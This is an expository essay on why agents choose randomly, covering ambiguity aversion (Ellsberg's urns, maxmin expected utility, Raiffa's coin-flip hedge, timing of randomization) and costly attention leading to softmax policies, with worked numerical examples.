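# Random choice as a hedge against ambiguity and as a by-product of costly attention

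## Stochastic policies, ambiguity and costly attention: the basic ideas

A stochastic policy assigns a probability to each available action and then draws one. Economists, game theorists, psychologists and AI researchers all work with such policies, and all face the puzzle that an agent that knows which action is best has no evident reason to sometimes take another. There are two well-developed explanations for why an agent might still choose randomly. The first is that the agent cannot determine the probabilities of the outcomes, so it mixes its actions as a hedge, with gains in some states of the world offsetting losses in others. The second is that finding the best action takes more effort than it is worth, so the agent acts on partial information and its choices vary. Both can produce a softmax policy, which much AI training also aims for.

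### Policies and their entropy

Take an agent with two actions, A and B. It might pick A 57% of the time and B 43%, or A 90% and B 10%, or always A. Entropy measures how spread out these probabilities are. For a policy that gives action $a$ the probability $p(a)$, it is

$$H(p) = -\sum_a p(a)\log p(a).$$

With logarithms to base 2, an even split has an entropy of 1 bit, the 57/43 policy about 0.99, the 90/10 policy about 0.47, and the policy that always picks A zero. So the 57/43 policy is very nearly a coin toss, even though it clearly favours one option. Entropy measures only spread. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a study of language models trained on random rewards, warns that low entropy means a model assigns high probability to its own continuations, which is no evidence that they are right.

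### Why expected utility gives no reason to randomize

The standard theory of choice ranks actions by expected utility: the value of each possible outcome, weighted by its probability and summed. Suppose A has an expected utility of 10 and B of 9. The 57/43 policy then yields 0.57 × 10 + 0.43 × 9 = 9.57, and always picking A yields 10. In general,

$$E[U] = \sum_a p(a)\,E[U \mid a] \;\le\; \max_a E[U \mid a],$$

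because a weighted average cannot exceed the largest of the numbers that go into it. Expected utility is linear in the action probabilities. Each percentage point that moves from B to A adds 0.01, at the start and at the end alike, so there is never a reason to stop partway. Ortega and Lee (2014), in *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, put the point geometrically. The possible policies form a line segment for two actions, a triangle for three, and so on upwards; a linear function on such a shape always reaches its maximum at a corner, and the corners are the deterministic policies.

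Ties are the one exception. If A and B are both worth 10, every mixture is also worth 10, so the agent can flip a coin but gains nothing by it. Adding a cent to A makes flipping a mistake. The same argument applies to a sequence of decisions, since the agent can treat the sequence as one choice among complete plans. A strict preference for randomizing therefore needs some further explanation. This matters for empirical work because, as Agranov and Ortoleva (2022) point out in *Revealed Preferences for Randomization*, anyone who strictly prefers to randomize is not maximizing expected utility with complete preferences.

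The linearity argument implicitly makes two assumptions. The first is that the agent has a single probability for each outcome, which it needs to compute $E[U \mid a]$. The second is that this computation takes no effort, although finding the best action may mean evaluating every action on the list. The hedging account drops the first assumption, and the costly-attention account drops the second.

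### Ellsberg's two urns

The classic case against single probabilities is a thought experiment that Daniel Ellsberg published in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961). Urn I contains 100 balls, red and black, in a ratio unknown to you. Urn II contains 50 red balls and 50 black. You name a colour, draw a ball from one of the urns, and win $100 if it is that colour.

Most people, judging by the informal answers that Ellsberg had gathered, do not care whether they bet on red or black within either urn. Yet they would rather bet on red from Urn II than on red from Urn I, and they would also rather bet on black from Urn II than on black from Urn I. (A small minority has the opposite preferences, and some people are indifferent throughout.)

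No single probability is consistent with both preferences. Let $p$ be the probability that you assign to drawing red from Urn I. If you prefer to bet on red from Urn II, where the chance is one half, then $p$ must be below one half. If you also prefer to bet on black from Urn II, then $1-p$ must be below one half, so $p$ must be above it. Risk aversion can't explain the pattern either, because all four bets have the same two prizes, so you should take the bet with the better chance however much you value $100.

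Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2024), in *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion*, made the known urn slightly worse, so that a bet on it could not be explained by indifferent people breaking the tie in favour of the familiar urn. The known urn held 49 white balls and 51 red, the unknown urn held green and yellow balls, and subjects could bet on white, green or yellow. Someone who bets on white must think yellow has at most a 49% chance, but then green has at least a 51% chance and is the better bet. In the simplest version of the experiment, 26 of 58 subjects still bet on white. This share is an imperfect measure of preferences, because some subjects had evidently not thought the bets through. In other versions, short explanatory videos shifted the choices even though they added no facts relevant to the payoffs.

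Ambiguity is uncertainty in which the probabilities themselves are unknown, as in Urn I. Ambiguity aversion is a preference for known over unknown probabilities, beyond any dislike of risk. Ellsberg describes people who show it as acting as if the worst outcomes were somewhat likelier than their best estimates suggest, though they do not actually expect the worst.

### Ranking options by their worst case

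Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler turned this kind of caution into an exact rule, maxmin expected utility, in 1989. In Gilboa and Schmeidler's model the agent has a set $C$ of plausible probability distributions instead of a single one. It works out the expected utility of each option under every distribution in the set, and ranks the options by the lowest figure:

$$V(f) = \min_{P \in C} E_P[u(f)],$$

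where $f$ is an option and $u$ gives the utility of its outcomes.

Suppose an agent considers any share of red balls in Urn I between 30% and 70% plausible, and measures utility in dollars. A bet on red from Urn I is then worth 30, since the worst plausible case is 30% red. A bet on black is also worth 30, since its worst case is 70% red. Either bet on Urn II is worth 50. These values reproduce all of the usual answers, including the indifference between colours, because the two bets on Urn I have different worst cases and the agent therefore evaluates them with different probabilities.

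How cautious the rule makes the agent depends on $C$. If $C$ contains a single distribution, the rule is ordinary expected utility. If it contains every share of red from 0% to 100%, a bet on Urn I is worth nothing. The known urn can still be the worse choice, since red from Urn I is a much better bet if Urn I is in fact 70% red. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* distinguishes options that are at least as good under every distribution in the set from options that only have the higher minimum. Urn II has only the higher minimum, so a reasonable person could reject the rule without making an arithmetic error.

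Random choice can matter here because the agent's valuation of mixtures is no longer linear. Under any one distribution, the expected utility of a mixture is the weighted average of the expected utilities of its parts. But when the agent considers the lowest expected utility across several distributions, a mixture can do better than any of its parts. One of Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms allows for this by requiring that, if the agent is indifferent between two options, a mixture of them is at least as good as either. This is why the coin flip that the decision theorist Howard Raiffa proposed in 1961 can serve as a hedge for bets on the unknown urn.

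### Rational inattention

Now suppose instead that computation is not free. In the theory of rational inattention, which goes back to work by the economist Christopher Sims, agents choose what to learn about and how much, and information is costly. *Rational Inattention* (Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt, 2021) uses the example of an employer deciding whether to hire an applicant of unknown quality. More scrutiny would improve the decision but takes effort, so at some point the employer stops and decides on an impression. Two equally good applicants can then get different answers because one happened to make a better impression. The employer takes whichever action looks best given the impression, so the randomness comes entirely from the impression and not from drawing lots. An outsider who knows the applicant's true quality but sees only the decision will still observe a stochastic policy.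 The usual models make the cost of information proportional to the expected reduction in the entropy of the agent's beliefs. Matějka and McKay proved in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (2015) that, with this cost, the choice probabilities follow a softmax-like formula.

### The softmax policy

A softmax policy has action probabilities proportional to base probability times the exponential of scaled reward:

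$$\pi(a) = \frac{\pi_0(a)\,e^{\beta r(a)}}{\sum_b \pi_0(b)\,e^{\beta r(b)}}.$$

Here $r(a)$ is the reward for action $a$, the AI researcher's counterpart to utility. The base policy $\pi_0$ is a reference distribution over actions, such as the agent's habits before it looked at the rewards. The inverse temperature $\beta$ sets the weight on reward, and a higher value makes the policy less random. Suppose the base policy is an even split between actions A and B, and A's reward is higher by 1. At $\beta = 0$ the agent ignores the rewards and keeps the even split. It picks A 57% of the time at $\beta = 0.28$, about 73% at $\beta = 1$, and more than 99% at $\beta = 5$.

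The base policy can matter as much as the rewards. If it gives A a probability of only 20%, the agent still picks A only about 40% of the time with the same advantage of 1 and $\beta = 1$. The agent never picks an action that has zero probability under the base policy, however high its reward.

The formula is the solution to an optimization problem, and stating the problem takes one more definition. KL divergence (for Kullback and Leibler) measures how far one probability distribution departs from another:

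$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}.$$

It is zero when the two distributions agree, and it grows as $\pi$ puts weight on actions that the base policy rarely takes. It is not a distance in the strict sense, since swapping the two distributions generally changes the result. The softmax policy is the unique maximizer of

$$E_\pi[r] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0).$$

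Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, gives a short proof and also shows that with a uniform base policy the penalty amounts to a bonus for entropy. (Dymetman writes $\beta$ for the temperature, the inverse of the quantity here; both conventions are common.) Unlike expected utility, this objective is curved in the probabilities. As the probability of B approaches zero, the marginal penalty for reducing it further grows without limit, so the optimum always gives B some probability.

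In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a language model to maximize a reward model's score minus a KL penalty for drifting from a reference model, which serves as the base policy (Lambert, *Lecture 10*, 2026). According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the penalty keeps the model near the region where the reward model was trained. *SAGE* (2026), however, lists several newer recipes that drop the penalty when a program can check the answers.

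### Other reasons to randomize

Ambiguity and costly attention are not the only reasons for a stochastic policy. An agent that is still learning may try actions at random to find out what they do, although in principle a fixed schedule of trials could work as well. An agent whose opponent predicts its moves, such as a penalty taker facing a goalkeeper, has to be unpredictable. The linearity argument does not apply there because the opponent's behaviour depends on the policy. Imperfect recall can also make randomizing worthwhile. Suppose a driver cannot tell two exits apart, and gets 0 for taking the first, 4 for taking the second and 1 for driving past both. A fixed rule yields at most 1, but driving on with probability two thirds at each exit yields 4/3 on average. These cases have large literatures of their own, and the comparison between hedging and inattention is clearer without them.

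### Where the randomness comes from, and what it does

Suppose someone derandomizes the earlier agent, which picks A 57% of the time and B 43%, by making it always pick A. What would be lost?

If A has the higher expected utility and the agent assigns a single probability to every relevant event, always choosing A raises expected utility by 0.43 times the difference between the options. If the mixture was a hedge, always choosing A gives up its protection in the states where A turns out badly. If the 43% came from partial information, the agent was choosing B when its evidence favoured B, and always choosing A ignores that evidence. We can't tell from the percentages which of these is true. Even within the softmax formula, 57/43 could come from a small reward advantage for A and an even base policy, or from no reward advantage and a 57/43 base policy.

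The source of randomness in choice does not determine its effect. Agranov and Ortoleva distinguish three possible sources in people: preferences that vary from one occasion to the next, mistakes around stable preferences, and a deliberate wish to randomize. Whatever its source, randomness may limit losses, keep an opponent guessing, or have no useful effect. For example, if a disorganized police dispatcher sends out patrols at irregular hours, burglars cannot plan around them, even though nobody intended the irregularity as a defence. Conversely, a firm that deliberately tosses a coin to choose between two bids gets no protection from the toss if its rival sees the result before bidding.

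## How a coin flip can hedge against unknown probabilities

### Raiffa's argument

Howard Raiffa published the argument in November 1961, as a comment on Ellsberg's paper. Go back to Urn I, with its unknown mixture of red and black balls, and suppose that you may name either colour and will win $100 if the ball matches. Toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, bet on red; if it lands tails, bet on black. Now take the two possible balls in turn. If the ball is red, you win when the coin landed heads, so your chance is one half. If the ball is black, you win when the coin landed tails, and your chance is again one half. With $p$ for the unknown share of red balls, the overall chance of winning is

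$$\tfrac12\,p + \tfrac12\,(1-p) = \tfrac12,$$

and $p$ has dropped out.

The coin flip changes what your winnings depend on, though you learn nothing about $p$ from it. A bet on red depends only on the ball, while the coin-flip bet wins when the coin and ball match, which has probability one half even if every ball in the urn is red. Ellsberg (2001) accepted this analysis in *Risk, Ambiguity and Decision*, the published version of his 1962 doctoral thesis. On his account, an ambiguity-averse agent cares about the probabilities of its payoffs, so unknown probabilities of events trouble it only when they make the probabilities of its payoffs unknown too.

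For anyone who still doubts the result, Raiffa suggested imagining that the experimenter has already drawn the ball and is hiding it. Whichever colour it is, the coin toss gives you an even chance of winning.

Raiffa also concluded that a free choice of colour in Urn I should be worth at least as much to you as a known even chance of $100, because you can always toss a coin to choose the colour. Most of Raiffa's students did not bid that way at first. They might offer $35 for a free choice of colour in the known urn and $5 for the same choice in the unknown one. Ellsberg reports that they eventually offered the same for both after Raiffa brought up the coin. The bids were hypothetical and the students heard the argument from their teacher, so this is better evidence that people can follow the argument than that they think of it unprompted.

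### The uncertainty aversion axiom

The economist David Schmeidler made the appeal of such mixtures into an axiom, which appears in *Subjective Probability and Expected Utility without Additivity* (1989). To state it, write each option as a list of utilities, one for each state of the world. A bet on red is (100, 0), which means 100 if the ball is red and 0 if it is black. A bet on black is (0, 100). An even mixture of the two, worked out state by state, is (50, 50), because in either state it gives an even chance of 100 and 0. The axiom then reads

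$$f \sim g \;\Rightarrow\; \alpha f + (1-\alpha)g \succsim f \quad \text{for every } \alpha \text{ between 0 and 1},$$

where $\sim$ stands for indifference and $\succsim$ for "at least as good as". An expected-utility maximizer satisfies this too, but only ever with indifference. Ellsberg's typical respondent is indifferent between red and black in Urn I and strictly prefers (50, 50), which is what a bet on Urn II offers. That strict preference is the taste for hedging.

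Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, the working paper behind the maxmin rule, combined this axiom with a weakened version of an older one. Under the standard independence axiom, an agent that prefers $f$ to $g$ must still prefer $f$ when both are mixed with the same third option $h$ in the same proportion. But $h$ might offset the losses of $g$ without helping $f$, so the agent could reasonably reverse its preference. Gilboa and Schmeidler therefore kept independence only for an $h$ that pays the same in every state, since a constant payment can't offset anything. Together with some routine axioms (a complete and transitive ranking, continuity, and never ranking an option lower if it is at least as good in every state), the two axioms are equivalent to the maxmin rule with a closed and convex set $C$ of distributions.

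It's easy to see from the rule itself that mixing can help. Take a mixture with weight $\lambda$ on $f$ and $1-\lambda$ on $g$, write $V$ for the maxmin value, and let the options stand for their utilities. For every distribution $P$ in $C$,

$$E_P[\lambda f + (1-\lambda) g] = \lambda E_P[f] + (1-\lambda)E_P[g] \;\ge\; \lambda V(f) + (1-\lambda)V(g),$$

because neither option can do worse under $P$ than in its own worst case. Since this holds for every $P$, it holds for the one that is worst for the mixture, and therefore

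$$V(\lambda f + (1-\lambda) g) \;\ge\; \lambda V(f) + (1-\lambda)V(g).$$

The value of a mixture is concave in $\lambda$, so its graph never falls below the straight line joining the values of the two pure options. The value stays on the line if a single distribution is the worst case for both $f$ and $g$, and otherwise rises strictly above it.

Randomizing is worthwhile only when the mixture is worth more than the better option, and rising above the line does not guarantee this. The line runs from the value of the worse option to the value of the better one, so a mixture can beat the average of the two and still fall short of the better one. When the two options are equally good, as in Ellsberg's symmetrical urn, any rise above the line is enough.

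### A worked example

Suppose the urn holds green and yellow balls. Winning a bet on green gives the agent 100 units of utility, and winning a bet on yellow gives 60. The agent considers any probability of green between 0.3 and 0.7 plausible. At worst, the bet on green has an expected utility of 0.3 × 100 = 30, and the bet on yellow has 0.3 × 60 = 18. A maxmin agent that had to pick one bet would pick green.

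Now let it bet on green with probability $q$ and on yellow otherwise. If the ball turns out green, its expected payoff is $100q$. If the ball turns out yellow, it is $60(1-q)$. To make the unknown probability irrelevant, set the two equal:

$$100q = 60(1-q) \quad\Rightarrow\quad q = \frac{60}{160} = 0.375.$$

The expected payoff is then 37.5 for either colour, and therefore under every distribution. The agent bets on yellow more often than on green, even though yellow is the poorer bet, because the smaller prize must be bet on more often to give the same expected payoff.

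When $q$ is below 0.375, the agent earns more on yellow balls, so the worst plausible case is a 0.7 probability of green. The expected payoff is then $18 + 52q$, which rises with $q$. When $q$ is above 0.375, the worst case is a 0.3 probability of green, and the expected payoff is $42 - 12q$, which falls with $q$. The worst-case payoff is therefore highest at $q = 0.375$.

| Probability of betting on green | Expected payoff if the ball is green | Expected payoff if the ball is yellow | Worst plausible expected payoff |
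|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60 | 18 |
| 0.25 | 25 | 45 | 31 |
| 0.375 | 37.5 | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 30 | 36 |
| 0.75 | 75 | 15 | 33 |
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 30 |

A plain fair coin, at 36, already captures most of the gain, so the agent doesn't need to get the probabilities exactly right.

The guarantee covers only the expected payoff. Mixing replaces unknown chances with known ones, but a single play still ends with 100, 60 or nothing, and if the ball is green the agent gets nothing 62.5% of the time. If the probability of green is 0.7, always betting on green would earn an average of 70, which is 32.5 more than the mixture earns. If the probability is 0.3, the mixture earns only 7.5 more than always betting on green. A maxmin agent accepts this trade-off, but someone who thought both probabilities about equally likely could reasonably refuse it.

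### When a mixture beats every single action

The hedge works because the two bets do badly in different states. If we replace the bet on yellow with a second bet on green that pays 60, the new bet is also worth 18 at worst, but both bets now do badly when green balls are rare. The same 0.375 mixture then has a worst case of only 22.5, the weighted average of 30 and 18, so the agent should take the larger bet. The worst-case values of two actions therefore aren't enough to tell whether mixing them would provide a hedge.

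A coin flip also helps only if neither action is better across the whole range of plausible probabilities. Green and yellow have equal expected payoffs when $100p = 60(1-p)$, where $p$ now stands for the probability of green, so the tipping point is $p = 0.375$, which lies within the range from 0.3 to 0.7. If the agent learns that the probability is at least 0.4, it still doesn't know the exact value, but green is now the better bet under every plausible distribution. Always betting on green has a worst-case expected payoff of 40, compared with 37.5 for the mixture, so the agent no longer benefits from randomizing.

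Finally, randomizing helps only if no available action is safe enough in all states. Suppose the agent can also take a sure payment of 40. It takes the payment outright, because 40 exceeds 37.5, the worst case of the best mixture of bets. Mixing the payment with the bets doesn't help either, because the payment is the same in both states and so has no gain in one to offset a loss in the other. If the agent takes the payment with probability $s$ and otherwise plays the best mixture, its worst case is $40s + 37.5(1-s)$, which is highest at $s = 1$.

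The answer changes when the sure payment is 35, because the mixture is worth 37.5. The payment is still more than either bet pays at worst, 30 and 18, so an agent that compared it with each bet separately would wrongly accept it. A maxmin agent that considers actions one at a time makes this mistake for any payment between 30 and 37.5.

Saito (2014), in *Preferences for Flexibility and Randomization under Uncertainty*, turned a similar observation into an axiom: if a sure payoff is at least as good as a choice between two options, then adding those options to the sure payoff is worth nothing. This is a much weaker version of a principle from the economist David Kreps, which says that if one menu is at least as good as another, adding the second menu's options to the first never helps. An agent that hedges violates Kreps's principle. The bet on green is worth 30 by itself and the bet on yellow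 is worth 18, but having both available is worth 37.5. An agent that held the bet on green would therefore pay up to 7.5 for the right to switch to yellow, even though it would never choose yellow over green if it had to settle on one.

### Less extreme forms of ambiguity aversion

The maxmin rule treats every distribution in $C$ as fully plausible and ignores everything outside it. Variational preferences, which Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini introduced in 2006, replace this sharp boundary with a penalty $c(P)$ that is larger for less plausible distributions:

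$$V(f) = \min_P \,\{E_P[f] + c(P)\}.$$

Maxmin is the special case in which the penalty is zero inside $C$ and infinite outside. Suppose the agent's best guess for the probability of green is 0.5 and the penalty is $80(p-0.5)^2$. The agent then does best by betting on green with probability 0.5, for a value of 38.75. It expects 50 if the ball is green and 30 if it is yellow. It stays partly exposed to yellow because betting on green has the higher expected payoff at its best guess, and full insurance would lower that payoff by more than the protection is worth. If the coefficient were 400 or more instead of 80, the agent would stay so close to its best guess that it would always bet on green.

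In the smooth ambiguity model, which Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2012), in *On the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, defended against a set of Ellsberg-style thought experiments, the agent assigns a weight $\mu(P)$ to each candidate distribution. It then averages a concave function $\phi$ of the expected utilities:

$$V(f) = \sum_P \mu(P)\,\phi(E_P[f]).$$

The concavity of $\phi$ makes the agent dislike options whose expected utility varies a lot from one candidate distribution to another. Suppose the agent thinks the probability of green is either 0.3 or 0.7, with equal weight on each. With $\phi(x) = -e^{-x/10}$, it bets on green about 60% of the time. With the logarithm, a milder choice of $\phi$, it always bets on green. So an ambiguity-averse agent may prefer not to randomize if one action looks good enough on average. When the two colours carry the same prize and the agent's information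 about them is symmetrical, all three rules favour the fair coin.

In the urns that Kuzmics and colleagues used, a coin flip to decide between betting on green and betting on yellow wins half the time whichever ball comes up, whereas a bet on white wins 49% of the time. The coin flip is better in every state, so an agent that follows the maxmin, variational or smooth rule can't choose white when the coin flip is offered as a separate option.

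Ellsberg's own rule allows for optimism as well as caution. In its simplest form, the agent puts weight $\alpha$ on the best plausible case and the remaining weight on the worst. For the red and black urn with a plausible range of 30% to 70%, a bet on either colour is then worth $30 + 40\alpha$, while the coin flip is worth 50. The gain from flipping is 20 at $\alpha = 0$, 10 at $\alpha = 0.25$, and zero at $\alpha = 0.5$. An agent with a higher $\alpha$ prefers to bet on a colour without flipping, and Ellsberg suspected that his own $\alpha$ was unusually high.

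All of these calculations assume that people take the coin's probabilities at face value, which they often don't. In *Allais, Ellsberg, and Preferences for Hedging*, Dean and Ortoleva model an agent who is pessimistic about known odds as well as unknown ones. They show that a taste for hedging then no longer guarantees the usual Ellsberg choices. For example, someone who values a known even chance of 100 at only 25 would prefer a bet on red with a worst-case value of 30 to the coin flip, even though the coin removes all of the ambiguity.

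### Criticism or description

Raiffa meant the argument as a criticism. If a coin turns Urn I into an even chance, nobody has a reason to pay extra for Urn II, and people who do have overlooked something. Kuzmics later proved a general version. As Kuzmics and colleagues summarize it, an agent that can randomize and sticks to the result never makes choices that reveal ambiguity aversion and conflict with expected utility. In the green and yellow example, the maxmin agent accepts a sure 40 and turns down a sure 35. An expected-utility maximizer that gives green a probability of 0.375 does the same, since either bet is worth 37.5 to it. An observer who saw only these decisions could not tell the two agents apart.

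The expected-utility maximizer values the urn at 37.5 with or without the coin, but for the maxmin agent the value drops to 30 if the coin is taken away. This difference is the basis of the reply to Raiffa. Someone who strictly prefers to toss the coin is displaying the preference that Schmeidler's axiom describes, and Kuzmics and colleagues note that ambiguity aversion can be regarded as a preference for randomization. Raiffa's argument shows how an ambiguity-averse agent can satisfy that preference, but it is no reason for the agent to give the preference up.

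Ellsberg openly accepted that this reply means violating the standard independence axiom, under which a lottery between two equally good prizes is exactly as good as either prize. He considered an agent that gives equal weight to its best guess and its worst case, with a plausible range for red of 25% to 75%. On a scale where $100 is worth 10, this agent values a bet on either colour at 3.75 and a coin toss between the two bets at 5. Whether this violation is irrational depends on whether the axiom is compelling when the prizes are themselves bets on an unknown urn. The usual defence of the axiom is that you will end up with only one of the prizes, so the other can't matter. Ellsberg answered that the other prize does matter, because it affects how likely you are to win.

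Raiffa's argument also requires a free choice of colour, which Ellsberg's comparisons between the urns did not give, as Ellsberg had pointed out in a footnote to the 1961 paper. If only a bet on red is available, tossing a coin does not help, because there is no second bet to offset the first. Ellsberg guessed that the students whom Raiffa had persuaded would go back to bidding about $5 for a bet on red alone, but Raiffa had not tested this. Saito shows formally that an agent who is fully convinced that the coin toss works as a hedge pays a premium for the known urn only when the experimenter chooses the colour. An investor who can buy shares in an untried mine but cannot bet on its failure is likewise unable to hedge by tossing a coin.

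The hedge also works if someone else flips the coin. Ellsberg would pay as much for a bet on red from Urn I as for one from Urn II if he knew that the person offering it had flipped a coin to decide which colour to offer. The same goes for an urn that someone had filled at random from a large population of balls, half of them red. In each case he knows the odds of winning, regardless of who did the randomizing or why.

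Ellsberg thought this kind of hedging might help explain why statisticians like random samples. The statistician L. J. Savage, a founder of modern expected-utility theory, found the habit puzzling, since an ideal reasoner would pick the most informative sample. He suggested that randomizing makes a result more useful to other people and protects researchers from their unconscious biases. Ellsberg added that a statistician with a random sample can say with confidence how accurate the method will be in the long run, without trusting a vague opinion about which sample is representative. Ellsberg was conjecturing about other people's motives, and Savage's explanations could account for much of the same behaviour.

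Saito identifies two further assumptions in Raiffa's argument. The agent must believe that the toss removes the ambiguity, even though the agent will hold an ordinary bet on one colour once the coin has landed. It must also go through with the bet on black when the coin lands tails, even if it slightly prefers red.

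## When the hedge works: who sees the draw, and whether the agent keeps to it

Raiffa's coin flip, with a bet on red after heads, a bet on black after tails and a prize of 100, has four possible cases:

| | Ball is red | Ball is black |
|---|---|---|
| Coin lands heads | 100 | 0 |
| Coin lands tails | 0 | 100 |

Raiffa reads the table by columns, each of which gives an even chance of winning. Someone who reads it by rows can reply that the coin has only picked one of two ambiguous bets.

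### Early and late randomization

Economists call a draw early (or ex ante) if it comes before the uncertain event, and late (ex post) if it comes afterwards. The columns suit a late draw, because the ball already has its colour when the coin lands. The rows suit an early one. Monet and Vergopoulos (2023), in *Ambiguity, Randomization and the Timing of Resolution of Uncertainty*, treat the difference as the order of two calculations. For a maxmin agent that considers any share of red balls $p$ between 0.3 and 0.7 plausible, the two orders give

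$$\text{ball first:}\quad \min_p\left[\tfrac12\cdot 100p + \tfrac12\cdot 100(1-p)\right] = 50,$$

$$\text{coin first:}\quad \tfrac12\min_p 100p + \tfrac12\min_p 100(1-p) = 30.$$

In the first line, the agent averages over the coin and then takes the worst case. In the second, it takes the worst case of each bet and then averages, so it assumes an urn short of red balls if the coin lands heads and an urn short of black balls if it lands tails. An expected-utility maximizer has only one value of $p$, so it gets the same answer either way.

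The standard framework for studying ambiguity assumes the ball is drawn before the coin is tossed, and Monet and Vergopoulos object that this rules out a reasonable kind of caution. The same table describes an agent that bets on the coin and uses the ball to decide which side to back. Heads and tails each have a known even chance. Using a draw from the unknown urn to choose between them adds ambiguity where there was none, so an ambiguity-averse agent could well dislike the result. Monet and Vergopoulos see no general argument for either order and point out that many real problems do not specify one.

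Saito (2011), in *Preference for Randomization and Ambiguity Aversion*, gives weight to both readings. If a draw yields option $f$ with probability $\rho(f)$, its value is

$$V(\rho) = \delta \min_{P\in C}\sum_f \rho(f)\,E_P[f] \;+\; (1-\delta)\sum_f \rho(f)\min_{P\in C}E_P[f].$$

For one coin flip this comes to $50\delta + 30(1-\delta) = 30 + 20\delta$. An agent with $\delta = 1$ agrees with Raiffa. At $\delta = 0$ it is indifferent between tossing the coin and naming a colour, and at a negative $\delta$ it would rather not toss. Saito allowed for all three attitudes because of an experiment by Dominiak and Schnedler. Of the 35 subjects who liked late randomization, 17 were indifferent to early randomization, and the others were split between liking and disliking it.

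In the later model of choice between menus, Saito interprets $\delta$, which lies between 0 and 1, as the agent's belief that its own randomizing removes the ambiguity. The known urn is worth 50, so an agent that can choose which colour to bet on in the unknown urn would pay $20(1-\delta)$ more for the known one.

When the bets differ in value, a weak belief isn't enough to make the agent randomize. In the earlier example with prizes of 100 for green and 60 for yellow, the best mixture is worth 37.5 on the column reading but only 22.5 on the row reading, the weighted average of 30 and 18. Its overall value is therefore $22.5 + 15\delta$, compared with 30 for always betting on green, so the agent randomizes only if $\delta$ is above one half.

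Ke and Zhang (2020), in *Randomization and Ambiguity Aversion*, trace the effect of a coin flip to how the unknown probabilities come about. Their agent imagines Nature as a player that moves twice. Before the agent acts, Nature has picked a scenario $M$, which is a set of distributions, from a collection $\mathcal M$. After the agent acts, Nature picks one distribution from that scenario. The agent is pessimistic about both moves:

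$$V(\rho) = \min_{M\in\mathcal M}\;\sum_f \rho(f)\min_{P\in M}E_P[f].$$

A coin flip protects the agent against Nature's first move but not the second. Suppose the red share is between 0.3 and 0.5 in one scenario and between 0.5 and 0.7 in the other. A plain bet on either colour is worth 30. If a coin picks the colour, then in the first scenario the bet on red is worth at least 30 and the bet on black at least 50, for an average of 40. In the second scenario these values are swapped, so the coin flip is worth 40 overall and removes half of the loss from ambiguity. It would be worth the full 50 if Nature had fixed the exact share in advance, and 30 if there were a single scenario running from 0.3 to 0.7. Saito's rule with $\delta = 0.5$ also gives 40, because the double maxmin rule contains Saito's as a special case when $\delta$ is between 0 and 1.

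An agent may also actively dislike an early draw. In the model that Akita and Nakamura (2025), in *Randomization and ambiguity perception*, propose, the agent chooses how much ambiguity to perceive, for example by thinking harder to rule out some distributions, and pays a cost $c(M)$ that is higher for a narrower set $M$:

$$V(\rho) = \max_{M}\left[\sum_f \rho(f)\min_{P\in M}E_P[f] - c(M)\right].$$

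Their motivating case involves two bets, one on whether it is warm in Athens and one on whether it is warm in Beijing. Suppose the agent considers any chance between 30% and 70% plausible for each city, and has enough patience to settle only one of these chances at 50%. Either bet alone, with a prize of 100, is then worth 50, because the agent can study the city that matters. If a coin will choose the bet, the agent has to prepare for both cities. It can study one city and leave the other bet worth 30, or divide its effort, but either way the average is 40, which is 10 less than either bet alone is worth.

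Akita and Nakamura give a sharper example with just two states. The agent can freely adopt any range of probabilities for state 1 from $t/2$ to $(1+t)/2$, where $t$ is between 0 and 1. For a bet of 100 on state 1 it adopts the range from 0.5 to 1, and for a bet of 100 on state 2 the range from 0 to 0.5, so each bet is worth 50. For an early coin flip between the bets, it must use a single range for both, and every available range gives an average of 25. A late coin flip would still be worth 50. Oddly, although this example has the same form as the two-colour urn, they say that the effect does not apply to that urn, because both bets there depend on one unknown share and the coin adds no ambiguous event. They leave it to future experiments to test whether people dislike early draws for this reason.

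### What an opponent can see

When there is a real opponent, timing is a matter of fact. Suppose a rival fills the urn with 100 balls, of which between 30 and 70 must be red, and wants the agent to lose. A rival who has seen the coin puts in 30 red balls after heads and 70 after tails, and the agent wins 30% of the time. A rival who knows only that the agent will toss a fair coin cannot move the agent's chance of winning from 50%. If the rival sees the coin with probability $1-\delta$, the bet is worth $30 + 20\delta$. This is Saito's formula again, with $\delta$ now the probability that the agent's draw stays secret.

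For a policy $\pi$ and any set of actions, the two cases are

$$\text{opponent sees the draw:}\quad \sum_a \pi(a)\min_{P} E_P[a],$$

$$\text{opponent knows only the probabilities:}\quad \min_{P}\sum_a \pi(a)\,E_P[a].$$

The first expression is linear in the action probabilities, so some single action is always optimal. The second is concave, so a mixture can beat every single action. The opponent may be imaginary, like the adversary implied by a KL penalty, and serve only to make the planner cautious. In that case, whether mixing can help depends on which expression the planner uses.

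The gain from secrecy can be large. Delage, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2016), in *“Dice”-sion making under uncertainty*, describe a game in which a player names one of $K$ colours, then loses $1 if a ball drawn from an urn has that colour and wins $1 otherwise. The player knows nothing about the urn's composition. Every ball could be the colour the player names, so any fixed choice has a worst-case expected payoff of −1. A player who picks a colour at random loses with probability $1/K$ whatever the urn contains, for an expected payoff of $1 - 2/K$, which is 0 with two colours and 0.8 with ten. They use this game to prove that, for almost any ambiguity-averse measure of risk, there is some problem in which a random decision beats all fixed ones. The exception among the measures they study is the one that counts only the worst possible outcome, since a player who randomizes can still lose.

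In their other example, a manager must choose one of five projects, each with a good and a bad outcome, and the chances of the bad outcomes are uncertain. The probabilities can depart from the manager's estimates only by a limited total amount, which is enough to make any one of the three most promising projects certain to fail, but not all three. The best single project has a worst-case expected value of $0.50 million. Choosing among the three promising projects with probabilities of 47%, 30% and 23% raises this to $1.48 million, because an adversary has to set the chances of failure, within that limit, before it knows which project the manager will draw. If it could wait for the draw and then ruin the chosen project, the same mixture would have an expected value of about −$0.17 million, and the manager should choose the best single project instead.

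### Robust decision processes

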